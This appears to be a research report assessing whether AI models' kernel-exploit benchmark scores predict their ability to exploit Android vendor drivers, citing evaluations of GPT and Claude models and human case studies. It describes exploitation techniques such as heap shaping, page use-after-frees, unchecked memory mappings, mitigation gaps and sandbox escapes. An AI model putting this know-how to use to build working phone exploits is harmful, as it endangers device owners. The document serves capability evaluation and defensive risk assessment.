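| GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | two hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 24.9% | two hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 33.7% | six hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (September) | 30.3% | six-hour limit removed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | six-hour limit removed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | not stated |

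The Fable score comes from Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse in September than in July, although it had no time limit. OpenAI gives no reason for the drop, but such a change within one model suggests that gaps of a few points between models may come from the set-up.

None of these announcements gives a separate kernel score. OpenAI ran 869 of the tasks for GPT-5.6, including 186 kernel tasks, but its system card gives only the combined result. On a set of that size, GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% would be about 368 tasks. The other two groups contain 683 tasks, so it could have reached that score without exploiting a single kernel bug. That is very unlikely given what the expert testers found, but its kernel rate could be 15% or 50% with the same total. The May results are still the latest that show the kernel separately, and newer models have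 clearly overtaken the ones tested then.

### Bugs with published solutions

Because kernelCTF exploits are public, a model trained after their publication may have been trained on the solution to a task. ExploitGym and K-REPRO both keep agents from searching the web for exploits, but this doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Wang and colleagues point out that most ExploitGym tasks have no complete public solution, which limits the problem, although the kernelCTF tasks do have one.

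A model's score on old upstream bugs does not show how much it relied on remembering published exploits and how much on general methods learned from the write-ups, as human researchers learn them. Remembering the exploit for one particular bug would raise the upstream score but be of no use elsewhere, while some of the general methods could also work on vendor drivers.

Pu and colleagues looked for signs of memorised answers by splitting their bugs at 30 September 2024, their models' knowledge cutoff. GPT-5.1 Codex Max crashed the kernel with 59% of the bugs patched before that date and 52% of those patched after. The difference is well within the range of chance, but with only 58 bugs in one group and 42 in the other, the test could easily have missed a real drop of 20 percentage points. It also measured only crashes, while published write-ups probably help most with the later stages, where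 the agent has to choose heap objects and get past mitigations.

OpenAI has tested its models on complete exploits, but for V8 rather than the kernel. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39% on a new set of 20 V8 bugs from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and 5.5% on the new set, or 11.5% when runs could be longer.

Memorised answers may not explain all of that fall. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each of its 16 steps, whereas the new test counts only full code execution, so GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored lower on the new test anyway. Partial credit cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's fall, because its perfect score means it completed every step on every old bug, but other differences between the tests might. ExploitBench combines the best results of five tries, the new test includes official Chrome releases as targets, and some of the new bugs may not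 allow code execution at all. Contamination could still explain much of the fall from 100% to 39%, and the launch page has no equivalent test for recent kernel bugs.

Memorisation cannot explain all of the models' success, because GPT-6 Astra found and exploited two previously unknown bugs while working on the new V8 set. Irregular evaluates the hacking ability of AI models, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on its FrontierCyber challenges, which involve finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

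Contamination does the most harm to predictions of how well a model will exploit driver bugs, because it inflates the upstream score that the forecast starts from. It can also distort the ranking of models if one model's training data includes more of the published exploits than another's. It does the least harm when a low upstream score is used as reassurance that a model is weak at driver exploits. If a model makes a real attempt and still fails on bugs whose solutions it may have read, its low score is somewhat better evidence of weakness than the same score on fresh bugs.

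## Which exploitation skills do the two kinds of target share?

A vendor driver becomes part of the kernel once a phone loads it. It runs with the same privileges as the networking code that dominates kernelCTF and allocates memory from the same heap, and an attacker has to get past many of the same mitigations. An out-of-bounds write in a graphics driver can corrupt a core kernel structure in the next block of memory, just as one in the packet scheduler can. Much of the work of writing an exploit may therefore depend little on where the bug is, which is the best reason to expect a model that is good at upstream exploits to be good at driver exploits too.

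### How much depends on the location of the bug

Hu, Ding and colleagues analyzed 121 public exploits, including kernelCTF entries, for 102 Linux kernel bugs in *SoK*, a study presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They divided the exploits into three phases and catalogued 64 recurring attack vectors, the individual steps in such exploits.

| Phase | Attack vectors | Example |
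|---|---|---|
| From programming error to memory corruption | 13 | Freeing a structure that another thread still uses |
| From corruption to primitive | 24 | Overwriting a sensitive field in a heap object |
| From primitive to the attacker's goal | 27 | Changing the record of a process's privileges |

The study does not count how many vectors depend on which part of the kernel held the bug, but its descriptions allow a rough estimate. Only one vector clearly depends on this, running a malformed BPF program, which requires a flaw in the kernel's BPF checker. Two more use BPF as a tool, and at least three work only on x86 processors, whereas phones use Arm. So at most 58 of the 64 vectors could follow a bug in a phone's driver. They include the most common ones, overwriting a sensitive field in a heap object (73 exploits in the study's tables) and hijacking the kernel's flow of control (70).

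The true number is lower than 58 because some vectors rely on features that Linux has since removed, and because the study covers desktop and server systems, where programs can use parts of the kernel that Android closes to apps. The first-phase vectors also look more general than the work needed to use them. Any subsystem can free a structure too early, but to trigger this, an attacker has to learn how that particular subsystem manages its structures.

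### From reading the code to root

Reading a driver is often no harder than reading upstream code, because much of the source is public. The Mali driver code analysed in STAR Labs' *Solo*, for example, carries Arm's copyright notice and an open-source licence. For *Defects-in-Depth* (2024), Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues collected 1,533 releases of kernel source code from ten phone makers. But Android firmware also contains proprietary "blobs", and *Keep Me Updated* (2024) examines them, particularly those for graphics. An attacker may be able to read the kernel driver code that handles a command but not the supplier's software that normally prepares it.

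The two kinds of target have less in common in how the bug is triggered. The errors are familiar types, such as missing length checks and races, but each driver has its own commands. The Mali driver accepts most of its commands only after a set-up exchange, and the available commands differ between hardware generations. ExploitGym gives the agent a working trigger, so its scores don't measure skill at this stage.

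Heap shaping should be the skill that carries over best. Drivers often request memory through the same function as the rest of the kernel, so their blocks come from the same general pools. Knowing which core structures share a pool with the faulty block therefore helps with both kinds of target. Claude Opus 4.6 lacked this knowledge when it tried to fill a freed block with objects from the wrong pools. Page-level bugs are an exception because they can make heap shaping unnecessary.

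Techniques for gaining a primitive also recur. Maar and colleagues analysed 26 public exploits of Android kernels from 2020 to November 2023 and identified ten techniques that don't depend on a particular bug. They recorded the same sequence of techniques for an exploit of a use-after-free in Arm's Mali driver (CVE-2022-28350) and an exploit of a use-after-free in the core kernel's terminal code (CVE-2020-29661). But the sample is biased towards showing that skills transfer, because the researchers included only memory-safety bugs and left out logic errors and GPU-specific flaws, which ordinary methods are least likely to fit.

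The two kinds of target could share more mitigations than they do, because phone makers often leave out defences that are available to them. Defences available in version 6.1 of Google's Android kernel would have stopped 22 of the 26 exploits, or about 85%. Across 994 phone models, the kernels that phone makers shipped would have stopped far fewer, from 29% for Fairphone to 55% for Google. An AI model that fails on kernelCTF because of a mitigation might therefore succeed on a phone that lacks it. Samsung and Huawei phones also have their own defences, enforced by a layer of software beneath the kernel, and kernelCTF doesn't test a model against those.

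Raising privileges is almost the same for both kinds of target, because the kernel stores a process's privileges in a core structure. Android adds some work, because SELinux restricts even root and a filter blocks certain system calls from apps. An attacker who starts from a core kernel bug on the same phone faces both restrictions too, so the extra work comes from Android, not the driver.

### An ordinary bug in a graphics driver

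STAR Labs describes a case that shows how little of an exploit may depend on the driver. An intern at the firm had to adapt a Pixel 7 and 8 exploit to the Pixel 6 Pro, an older phone with a different Mali GPU. The original exploit combined two bugs in the graphics driver, one of which did not seem to work on the older phone.

The other bug was an integer overflow. The driver calculated how much memory it needed from numbers the app supplied, and very large numbers made the total exceed the integer's maximum and wrap around to a small value. The driver then requested a small block but positioned its data as if the block were large, which caused an ordinary out-of-bounds write.

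From there, the intern relied mostly on general Linux techniques to reach root with this one bug. A standard mitigation checks that data copied from a program stays inside its heap object, which blocked the usual attack on neighbouring small objects. The intern instead targeted larger allocations, which the kernel hands out in whole pages and which this check did not protect. The structures the intern corrupted there, such as page tables, belong to the core kernel and also appear in Hu and colleagues' catalogue.

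Knowing the driver still helped. The bug that had seemed useless leaked kernel addresses through the driver's event log. The intern read the source and found that the log leaked addresses on the Pixel 6 Pro too, but that the structure used in the original exploit existed only for newer GPUs. A different driver structure could replace it, giving a more direct but somewhat less reliable route to root.

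General kernel skill was enough to finish this exploit, and knowledge of the driver made a second approach possible. But the intern started with a published bug, a patch and a working exploit for similar phones, which had already solved much of the problem of triggering the bug. The intern's mentor suggested the page-table technique.

### An iPhone specialist on Android

Brandon Azad made a longer jump, from iPhones to an Android driver. Azad, who worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, had specialised almost entirely in iPhones and had never written a Linux kernel exploit. In August 2020 a colleague, Ben Hawkes, reported several bugs in Samsung's driver for its neural processing unit, a coprocessor for machine learning. Azad decided to exploit them on a Galaxy S10, partly to see how Android compared with the iPhone.

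The bugs were of a familiar kind, out-of-bounds writes caused by unchecked input. Azad began by working out how to exploit them if they were on an iPhone. The comparison proved useful because the driver shared a memory buffer with apps, and the kernel placed that buffer in a region much like one that had featured in an earlier iPhone exploit.

Azad mainly had to learn about Linux: how to arrange its memory, which structures were worth corrupting, and what final ability to aim for. Of the two most serious bugs, Azad chose the one that could alter a kernel stack, the working memory of a running task, because exploiting it required less knowledge of Linux's many structures.

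Colleagues supplied much of what was missing. Jann Horn, another Project Zero researcher, pointed out that Azad's first plan would not work because Linux delays the reuse of freed memory in the region Azad was trying to arrange. Horn later suggested both the system call that Azad eventually targeted and the kernel function used in the last step. Other plans failed because of the phone's configuration. One depended on an SELinux permission newer than the phone's software.

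Azad eventually gained the ability to read, write and execute in the kernel, and stopped there because the remaining steps didn't depend on the bug. Azad later judged that experience with iPhones had suggested ideas worth trying, although most of them failed.

The case supports transfer from kernelCTF more strongly than that verdict suggests. Azad mostly lacked knowledge of the core kernel, which kernelCTF exercises, rather than knowledge of the neural processor. The main exception was that Azad needed to control the addresses the coprocessor used for its buffers, and found a way to do so by luck. An expert in upstream exploits would already have had much of the knowledge that Horn provided.

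However, Hawkes had already found the bugs, explained them and shown that an ordinary app could reach the driver. Azad could also inspect the layout of kernel memory on a rooted test phone. People who try a new platform and give up rarely write about it, so these two successes don't show how often such attempts succeed.

### From people to models

AI models might not carry their skills over from kernelCTF to vendor driver exploits, even if human experts reliably do. A person has to understand the heap to write several kernel exploits, but part of a model's kernelCTF score might come from memorised solutions.

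In *Aftershock*, the closest experiment with a model, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol the patches for 152 upstream bugs that seemed to affect Android and asked it to attack unpatched Android kernels from an ordinary app. The model triggered 38 of the bugs and turned 17 of those into exploits that gained root and disabled SELinux enforcement, with Android's normal defences on. These exploits first ran on virtual phones. The model then adapted some to real Pixel phones and succeeded in 12 of 14 trials.

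This is good evidence that a model can apply kernel exploitation methods under Android's restrictions. It is weaker evidence about drivers, because the researchers selected only bugs in the core kernel that Google builds for all phones, which is the same kind of code that kernelCTF exploits attack.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the model remembered. The model had no web access, but ten of the 38 bugs already had published exploits. It exploited seven of those ten, compared with ten of the other 28. The difference could be due to memorised solutions, to the fact that people had already shown those ten bugs to be exploitable, or to chance, given how few bugs there were.

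The failures are more informative, because a shared skill matters most where it limits the model. Of the 21 bugs that the model triggered but did not exploit, 16 ended when the run reached its spending limit of $1,250. In most of these runs, the model had made progress with timing a race, arranging the heap or corrupting memory, but still depended on debugging aids that a real attacker's app would not have, and it reached the limit while trying to work without them. In the other five cases, the model concluded that no exploit was possible.

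Many driver exploits, like kernelCTF exploits, require winning races and arranging the heap. If models struggle with drivers because they lack these skills, progress on kernelCTF should bring similar progress on drivers. The benefit will be much smaller if they struggle with the hardware instead.

Suppose upstream exploits involve only the shared stages, driver exploits also involve driver-specific stages, and success at one set is independent of success at the other. A model that gets through the shared stages 10% of the time and the driver-specific stages 5% of the time would exploit 10% of upstream bugs and 0.5% of driver bugs. If a newer model gets through the shared stages 60% of the time but is no better at the driver-specific ones, it would exploit 60% of upstream bugs and 3% of driver bugs. The upstream score would rise by 50 percentage points and the driver score by 2.5. Even if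 the model always got through the shared stages, it would exploit only 5% of driver bugs.

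## When is a driver bug easier to exploit than an upstream bug?

That calculation assumes a driver exploit has all the stages of an upstream exploit plus a few of its own. Some driver bugs don't fit this assumption because they immediately give the attacker control that an upstream exploit gains only after a lot of work manipulating the heap.

### Access to whole pages

The kernel manages physical memory in pages, usually four kilobytes each. The heap divides these pages into small blocks, but drivers often deal with whole pages, because a graphics or video unit reads and writes memory itself. Before the unit starts work, the driver pins the pages the unit will use, which stops the kernel from moving or reusing them. The driver also maps the pages by adding them to the tables that determine what memory the unit or an app can access.

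If a driver makes a mistake when mapping memory, an app can gain access to memory that belongs to the kernel. In a page use-after-free, the driver releases a page but leaves a mapping to it in place. The kernel then reuses the page, perhaps for its own data, and the app can still read or change the contents. A driver can also map too large a range, which gives the app access to physical memory it shouldn't have.

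Several defences do little against such bugs. Heap hardening is little obstacle because an attacker with access to the whole page doesn't need to predict which heap blocks lie next to each other. KASLR does little because the attacker already has a working mapping to the memory. CFI doesn't stop an attacker who gets root by changing data, such as the record of a process's privileges, without diverting any jump.

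After a page use-after-free, the attacker still needs the kernel to reuse the page for something worth changing. Samsung's software layer beneath the kernel can also make chosen pages read-only to the processor, as Jamf's *From graphics driver to root shell* explains.

A page-level driver bug can give an attacker a starting point close to reading and writing any physical memory. Upstream exploits sometimes need more steps to get there. Mobile Hacking Lab's *Porting ghostlock (CVE-2026-43499) to the Samsung Galaxy A17* describes an exploit that starts from a use-after-free in the core kernel and works up to that level of access.

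### Three places to look for a bug

*OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) compares three kinds of kernel code as starting points for an attack from an ordinary app. Lukas Maar led the studies of Android drivers and defences described earlier and now works at the security firm Calif. Maar considers an exploit ideal if it succeeds almost every time, needs little adjustment between phones and works on as many phones as possible.

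| Location of the bug | Phones one exploit can cover | Typical starting point | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core kernel | Many brands | Limited control of one heap object | Needs adjusting for different kernels, brands and models |
| Chip maker's driver | Phones with that maker's chip | Whole pages | Most brands use several makers' chips |
| Phone maker's own driver | Much of one brand's range | Whole pages | An app often cannot reach the driver directly |

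Maar gives two reasons why exploits for the core kernel are fragile. Researchers have audited the code for years, so the remaining bugs tend to give an attacker only a little control over one heap object or depend on winning a race. The heap also behaves differently from phone to phone, because current phones run kernels from version 5.15 to 6.12, phone makers add their own patches and settings, and RAM size and processor core count affect how the kernel allocates memory.

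The Galaxy A17 case supports this. Nebula Security, the firm behind the kernelCTF entry described earlier, had used the bug to root a Pixel 10, and others had published versions of the exploit for several phones. Mobile Hacking Lab could reuse the first part of a OnePlus version but had to rework or replace almost everything after the first write to kernel memory. Still, a core kernel bug can work across vendors, and Maar praises Nebula Security's work for getting root on phones from several makers with a single bug.

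An exploit that works only on one maker's chips can still work on many phones. Cyber Security News reports that two STAR Labs researchers found ways to root nearly all Qualcomm-based Android phones through graphics driver bugs, including a page use-after-free. A Google bug report describes a page use-after-free in Imagination's PowerVR driver that an attacker could easily turn into a "universal Android root".

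Maar chose the third option, the code that phone makers add to Android for their own features. This code tends to be the same across a brand's phones, whatever chip they use. According to Calif, the work took a few weeks and produced one exploit chain each for Samsung, Xiaomi and the Oppo family, which includes OnePlus and Realme. Each chain uses a page use-after-free in one of the phone maker's drivers. If an ordinary app cannot reach that driver, the chain first takes over a more privileged process that can.

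The chains worked on a Galaxy S26, a Galaxy S26 Ultra, a Xiaomi 17, an Oppo Find X9 Ultra and a OnePlus Ace 6 Ultra. All five had locked bootloaders and standard firmware from July 2026, the latest available when Maar tested them in early August. *Root из ничего* (Antipov, 2026) adds a Galaxy S23 with Android 14 and notes that the phones had chips from Qualcomm, Samsung and MediaTek. Their kernels ranged from 5.15 to 6.12, and the code that got the kernel to reuse the freed page worked unchanged on all of them. This is strong evidence that this stage depends much less on kernel details than heap shaping does.

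The rest of the comparison is harder to check. Maar was explaining a choice after it was made. The project aimed for near-perfect reliability, but no success rate has been published. Calif's list of Android research contains only the first of four planned parts, and the other three are meant to describe the chains in detail. In September, Samsung fixed two bugs that Maar had found in its DualDAR component, but Antipov reports that Maar has not said how they relate to the Samsung chain.

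It is also unclear whether Maar used AI. Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt* describes the firm's business as vulnerability research with AI and lists an experiment in which OpenAI's Codex, given a foothold on a Samsung TV, got root. Maar's post has the same tag as Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026), a series that pairs leading models with human experts. However, Calif's summary of Maar's project credits only Maar, and its newsletter's list of posts in the series does not include this one. The three chains are evidence about how hard the bugs are to exploit, but they provide little evidence about what a model can do with them.

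### Two Pixel video drivers

Project Zero, the Google team that Azad worked for, provides a closer comparison. It exploited the video decoder drivers of the Pixel 9 and the Pixel 10. The same developers wrote both drivers, and both exploits gave full control of the kernel. The Pixel 9 exploit used a heap bug, and the Pixel 10 exploit used a page-level bug.

Exploiting a bug in the Pixel 9's BigWave driver required many of the skills kernelCTF tests (Google Project Zero, 2026). The bug let a background task keep using a video job's record after the kernel had freed it. The researcher, Seth Jenkins, had to fill the freed block with chosen data and find a use for a write that overwrote more than 2,000 bytes at once. CFI also restricted which kernel functions the exploit could substitute for others. Jenkins used Google's Gemini model only to write a file of routine helper code.

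Finding the bug took less than a day, though Jenkins used an analysis tool that had taken about four weeks to develop. In its review of the project, Google Project Zero (2026) estimates that a basic exploit took three weeks. KASLR was no obstacle, because a problem known since 2016 makes it ineffective on Pixel phones. The team thinks the exploit would have taken about six weeks longer if KASLR had worked, and that it might not have gone ahead.

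The Pixel 10 has a different video unit, so the team had to look for a new bug. Jenkins and Jann Horn, who had helped Azad with the Samsung driver, found one after reading the new driver's source code for two hours. The driver let a program map the unit's control registers but didn't check how much memory the program asked for, so a large enough request also mapped the kernel. Google Project Zero reported in May 2026 that reading and writing kernel memory at will took five lines of code, and that writing a full exploit took less than a day.

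| | Pixel 9 | Pixel 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bug | Use-after-free of a heap object | No limit on the range of memory mapped |
| Time to find it | Less than a day | Two hours |
| Time to exploit it | Three weeks | Less than a day |
| Heap shaping | Needed | Not needed |
| Effect of a working KASLR | About six more weeks | Little or none |

The last entry for the Pixel 10 is an inference from how the bug works. The kernel is always at the same physical address on a Pixel, which helped the team, but otherwise the team could have searched the mapped memory for the kernel.

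Three weeks is about 15 working days, so the Pixel 10 exploit took less than a fifteenth of the time. The team may have been faster partly because it had already exploited a driver by the same developers. But experience is unlikely to be the main reason, because the second bug needed so little further work to exploit. The Pixel driver gives programs direct access to the hardware, and that bug was in the code that provides this access. Linux's own driver for an older video chip from the same supplier uses a standard interface instead and has no equivalent code.

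### Why a low upstream score does not reassure

Many of the failures that lower a model's upstream score would not matter on the Pixel 10. Claude Opus 4.6 needed expert help to complete the heap work, and GPT-5.6 Sol often ran out of money while still working on races or the heap. The Pixel 10 bug involves neither races nor heap work. A model would have to find a missing check in an unfamiliar driver and identify what else was in the range of memory the bug exposed.

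Models may be fairly good at this kind of reasoning even when they are poor at heap exploits. Pu and colleagues' agent triggered most of the out-of-bounds bugs it tried, and a missing limit on a mapping is a similar error. That agent ran on an older model than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 exploited almost no kernel bugs in ExploitGym. A developer shouldn't conclude from GPT-5.4's kernel score alone that the model is no danger to phones, because the score is almost no evidence of how it would do on a bug like the Pixel 10's.

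The argument is weaker for page use-after-frees, because an attacker has to work out when the kernel allocates and releases each page. The same agent did worse on use-after-frees, where it had to work this out for objects. Timing can matter too. In *CVE-2024-44068*, Jin and Lecigne analyse a page use-after-free in a Samsung media driver that attackers exploited before a patch existed. The exploit had to free the memory while the driver was in the middle of an operation. A model that fails on kernelCTF because it handles races badly could fail on this bug for the same reason.

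A near-zero upstream score doesn't rule out that a model could exploit a driver bug. But none of this makes success likely, since such a model may not understand kernels well enough to exploit anything.

Easy bugs could also make it harder to predict how models rank, because most capable models might score near the maximum on a driver test made up mostly of bugs like the one in the Pixel 10.

A phone maker's code outside the kernel can offer an even easier route. IT-Administrator's *Root für jedermann* reports that the researcher Rasmus Moorats gained root access from an ordinary app on two OnePlus phones by combining two of the maker's own services. One passed unchecked text to a system command, and the other ran commands for any caller that already had root's user ID. The attack didn't exploit a driver or corrupt memory, so it required no skill with the kernel heap.

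### How many driver bugs are like this?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many driver exploits start from a page-level bug. Google Project Zero says Google has detected attackers using 16 Android driver vulnerabilities since 2023, but it doesn't divide them by type. The four graphics driver exploits in Google's 2023 review show only how often attackers use such drivers.

The closest figures come from Windows. In *100+ Kernel Bugs in 30 Days*, ydinkin used AI to scan 202 Windows drivers and got 521 findings. Of these, 45.3% would let a program directly read or write memory of its choice, and only 4.2% were use-after-frees. In the kernelCTF corpus, 82% of the bugs were use-after-frees or double frees. This suggests that drivers often have bugs that give an attacker strong control immediately, but it is weak evidence about phones. The scan covered only drivers that looked risky.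 The findings were also suspected bugs rather than exploited ones, and ydinkin had manually confirmed and reported only 15 of them.

Many vendor bugs are of the harder kind. The BigWave bug is one example. Хакер's *Уязвимость в KNOX затрагивала множество устройств Samsung, от Galaxy S9 до S25* (2026) describes another, a use-after-free in Samsung's own kernel code that went unfixed for about eight years. An ordinary app could trigger it by winning a race, but CFI made it difficult to exploit. The researchers, from LucidBit Labs, eventually found a way to refill the freed memory with data they chose. Although the bug was in a phone maker's code, the kind that Maar recommends, exploiting it took much the same skills as a kernelCTF entry. A low upstream score would be more informative about bugs like this one.

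Even an easy-to-exploit bug may be in a driver that apps cannot open. Both Pixel video drivers were accessible from the restricted process that decodes media, so Project Zero first had to take over that process through a flaw in an audio decoder. The decoder exploit took an estimated eight person-weeks, far longer than either driver exploit. The attackers in Jin and Lecigne's case were already running code in a privileged camera process. stack.watch's *DualDAR UAF Allows Root Code Exec on Samsung Mobile* (2026) lists one of Maar's two Samsung bugs as usable only by an attacker who already has high privileges.

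An extra stage lowers the chance that a model completes the whole attack, but it doesn't make the upstream score a better predictor. According to Antipov, the sandbox escapes in Maar's strategy can exploit a missing check on who is calling a service, a component that the maker exposed by mistake, or a badly checked file path. Shaping the kernel heap doesn't help with any of these. Exploits of graphics driver bugs usually don't need this stage. For instance, any unprivileged program could reach the PowerVR bug that Google reported.

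Vendors are also removing page-level bugs. Imagination Technologies lists a fix that stops programs from using its graphics driver to reach arbitrary physical pages. Google patched the Pixel 10 bug 71 days after a Project Zero researcher reported it, the first time a vendor had fixed one of the researcher's Android driver bugs within 90 days.

Progress has been uneven, though. Another BigWave bug, reported in February 2024, was still there in June 2025, even though the fix only swapped two lines of code. Five months after Project Zero reported its BigWave findings, it found the Pixel 10 bug in the same developers' next driver. The team still calls drivers a "soft target" and recommends regular security reviews, tighter limits on access, and rewriting the most vulnerable drivers in languages such as Rust that prevent many memory errors.

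If vendors eliminate the easy page-level bugs, more of the remaining driver exploits will require work on the heap, and a low kernelCTF score will become somewhat more reassuring. The change will reach phones slowly because many run old drivers long after a fix exists.

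## What do vendor drivers demand that kernelCTF does not test?

The Pixel 10's video driver took less than a day to exploit because its bug exposed the kernel's memory directly. Most driver bugs expose less. To exploit them, an attacker may have to learn how a GPU manages memory, work out undocumented commands, and diagnose failures on a phone that restarts when something goes wrong. No kernelCTF entry requires any of this. If AI models are much worse at these tasks than at heap exploitation, their upstream scores will overstate the danger to phones.

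### Two views of one page

A program uses virtual addresses, and the kernel keeps a page table that maps each one to a page of physical memory. A GPU has its own page tables, which its driver maintains. When an app uses the GPU to draw a picture, the driver enters the same physical page in both sets of tables. The app can then write the picture's data at one virtual address and the GPU can read it at another, without any copying.

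Before a GPU driver returns a page to the kernel, it must delete both the app's page-table entry and the GPU's. If it deletes only the app's entry, the GPU can still access the freed page, which is a page use-after-free. Nothing crashes at that moment, and the processor's page tables look correct. The networking bugs that dominate kernelCTF don't involve a second set of page tables, so a model can do well on them without reasoning about this kind of error.

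*The Way to Android Root* (Xing, Rodionov and Gong of Google, 2024) describes an example from Qualcomm's Adreno driver. The driver let an app attach blocks of memory to a larger region of graphics addresses and detach them again. It recorded each change while holding a lock, which keeps two threads from making changes at once, but updated the GPU's page table only after releasing the lock. If another thread detached and freed the memory in between, the driver mapped pages that no longer belonged to the app.

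This bug is an ordinary race condition, and someone who has studied races in networking code could notice that the driver releases the lock too early. The race was also unusually forgiving, because a failed attempt did not harm the kernel and the researchers could easily tell when an attempt had worked. They think an experienced kernel hacker who controls many physical pages has plenty of ways to proceed. The only part specific to graphics was the middle step, which was seeing that the race would leave a stale entry in the second page table and that this would give an app access to freed pages.

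### What knowledge of one driver is worth

*PhantomMap* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing one driver's memory management in detail. When an ordinary program asks for memory, Linux usually waits until the program first uses that memory, then chooses and maps a physical page in a single operation. Linux also checks pages before mapping them into a program, so that the program doesn't receive memory that holds the kernel's own data.

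Arm's Mali driver allocates memory in one operation and maps it in a later one without checking the pages. An attacker who can corrupt the driver's records between the two operations can gain access to physical memory that should be off limits, including the kernel's code. A modest heap bug can cause this corruption, even if the bug is outside the driver.

The team assessed the technique on 13 known bugs in the Android kernel and Mali drivers. It concluded that the technique would work for 11 of them with a demanding set of defences enabled, and it built complete exploits for four. One of those four bugs had no public exploit before. Another was in code that Google had added to the Mali driver for its Pixel phones. An existing exploit for that bug succeeded in 45% of 20 trials and the new one in 90%, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. When the team put a phone under heavy load, its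 exploit for a third bug worked 50% of the time, compared with 20% for existing exploits.

None of this helps on a phone with a Qualcomm graphics unit, because the Adreno driver allocates and maps memory together, leaving no gap between the two steps to exploit. The technique failed when the team tried it there. Detailed knowledge of one graphics driver may therefore be useless on another, and there is even less reason to expect knowledge of a server kernel to help.

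But PhantomMap still requires the skills that kernelCTF tests, because the attacker starts with a heap bug and has to get the driver's records into the right part of the heap. A model that can do this needs only one more piece of knowledge, which is now public. The team also released its analysis program, which searched the Mali source code for places where allocation and mapping happen separately. It reported 16 possible attack paths, of which 15 were real, and 12 of those allowed writing as well as reading.

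A model with access to the paper is in a very different position from one that has to find a comparable weakness in a driver nobody has analysed. What the paper teaches may also stop being useful, because the team wrote a check that prevents the Mali driver from mapping pages that don't belong to the graphics unit. The check slowed graphics work by an average of 0.56% on a Pixel 6 and 0.34% on a Pixel 7.

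### Commands without a manual

Driver interfaces have far fewer examples of use than networking code, which has public standards and many programs that use it. According to *SyzGen++* (2024), an earlier tool could record use by real programs for only about 10% of the driver interfaces it was meant to test. Examples matter because many commands work only in a certain order. One command may return a number that the next one needs, and without an example an attacker has to infer this from the code.

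Jin, Neal and Mendez, in *Evils in the Sparse Texture Memory* (2023), found little security research from before 2022 on PowerVR, long one of the least studied graphics lines. The driver had a very large number of commands. The researchers called some of them "arcane" and suggested reverse engineering the supplier's graphics libraries to learn how to use them. The page tables were unusual, with six page sizes from 4 kilobytes to 2 megabytes. One faulty feature was about ten years old.

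Yet public documentation helped the researchers find the faults in that feature. OpenGL, a standard interface for 3D graphics, lets a program reserve a large texture and back only parts of it with physical memory. The standard doesn't define what a program reads from the unbacked parts. The researchers examined how the PowerVR driver handled this case and found several errors, including a page use-after-free. A model can read a public standard as easily as a person can, and AI has since found a PowerVR bug.

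Language models may even have an advantage with obscure interfaces. *KernelGPT* (2024) uses a model to work out how to call parts of the kernel that lack a formal description, relying on the huge amounts of kernel code, documentation and examples in the model's training data. In *StepStone*, Zou, Pu and colleagues (2026) use a model to test graphics drivers through the vendors' own libraries, which already contain code for issuing valid commands. Both are tools for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. Fuzzing can work even when most of the commands are wrong, but writing an exploit requires a precise understanding of a few commands.

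Firmware is harder to study than the driver. A GPU has its own small processor, which runs firmware that passes work between the driver and the hardware. In a joint review with Arm, Google found that Mali firmware could write past the end of a buffer under very specific conditions. Triggering the flaw required a deep understanding of how the GPU executes instructions, and Arm's engineers helped Google confirm the attack. An outsider would not have had that help and might have had only the compiled firmware to work from, so tests of AI models on compiled programs are relevant here.

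Once an attacker understands the firmware, exploiting it may be easier than exploiting the kernel. The firmware's processor has limited resources, so it often lacks address randomisation and other standard defences. In the Mali case, limited control of the firmware was enough to get back into the kernel with higher privileges.

Android Authority reports that with Android 16, Google reduced the public history of the Pixel kernel's source code to a single entry. A code history shows which change fixed a bug and often why the programmer made it. Pu and colleagues' agent did much worse without such notes, and an agent working on a phone driver will often lack them.

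### Debugging on a phone

In a virtual machine, a researcher can pause the kernel, inspect any part of its memory, and restore a saved state after a crash. A retail phone allows almost none of this. It checks the kernel's digital signature at startup, so the researcher can't simply install a version with debugging features. *A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems* (2025) notes that tools for testing drivers on such phones must work within these checks, and it lists several driver fuzzers that need a physical device.

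Some makers let owners unlock the phone and install their own kernel, but this is becoming less common. Android Authority found that Samsung's One UI 8 software removed the unlocking option from phones sold outside the United States as well, including a Galaxy Z Fold 7.

A crash on a locked phone may leave only a short log. Seth Jenkins, who later exploited the Pixel video drivers, tried to identify a bug from six such logs. Google had obtained them from phones under attack but did not have the exploit. The logs suggested that the bug was in Qualcomm's signal processor driver and that the attackers had corrupted the heap. In one log, a number that should have been between 0 and about 6 was the date and time of the attack.

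Two of the four useful logs recorded crashes outside the driver, in the kernel's code for file notifications and pipes. This is typical of heap corruption, because the kernel crashes only when some other code uses the damaged memory. Jenkins (2024) gave up on identifying the bug from the logs and reviewed the whole driver instead. Over two and a half months, Jenkins and Jann Horn found six bugs in it, and Google reported that one of them had been exploited in real attacks. One of the others takes at least 14 hours to trigger, so every failed test wastes many hours.

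An attacker, who can change the exploit and rerun it, has an easier task than Jenkins had. Still, the case shows how little an expert could learn from a crash log alone. An AI agent attacking a locked phone would have similar logs at best, whereas it can examine a crash in detail when testing a kernelCTF exploit.

Debugging aids seem to matter more for writing exploits than for triggering bugs. Pu and colleagues' agent triggered bugs almost as well without a debugger, but many of GPT-5.6 Sol's unfinished Android exploits still depended on debugging aids.

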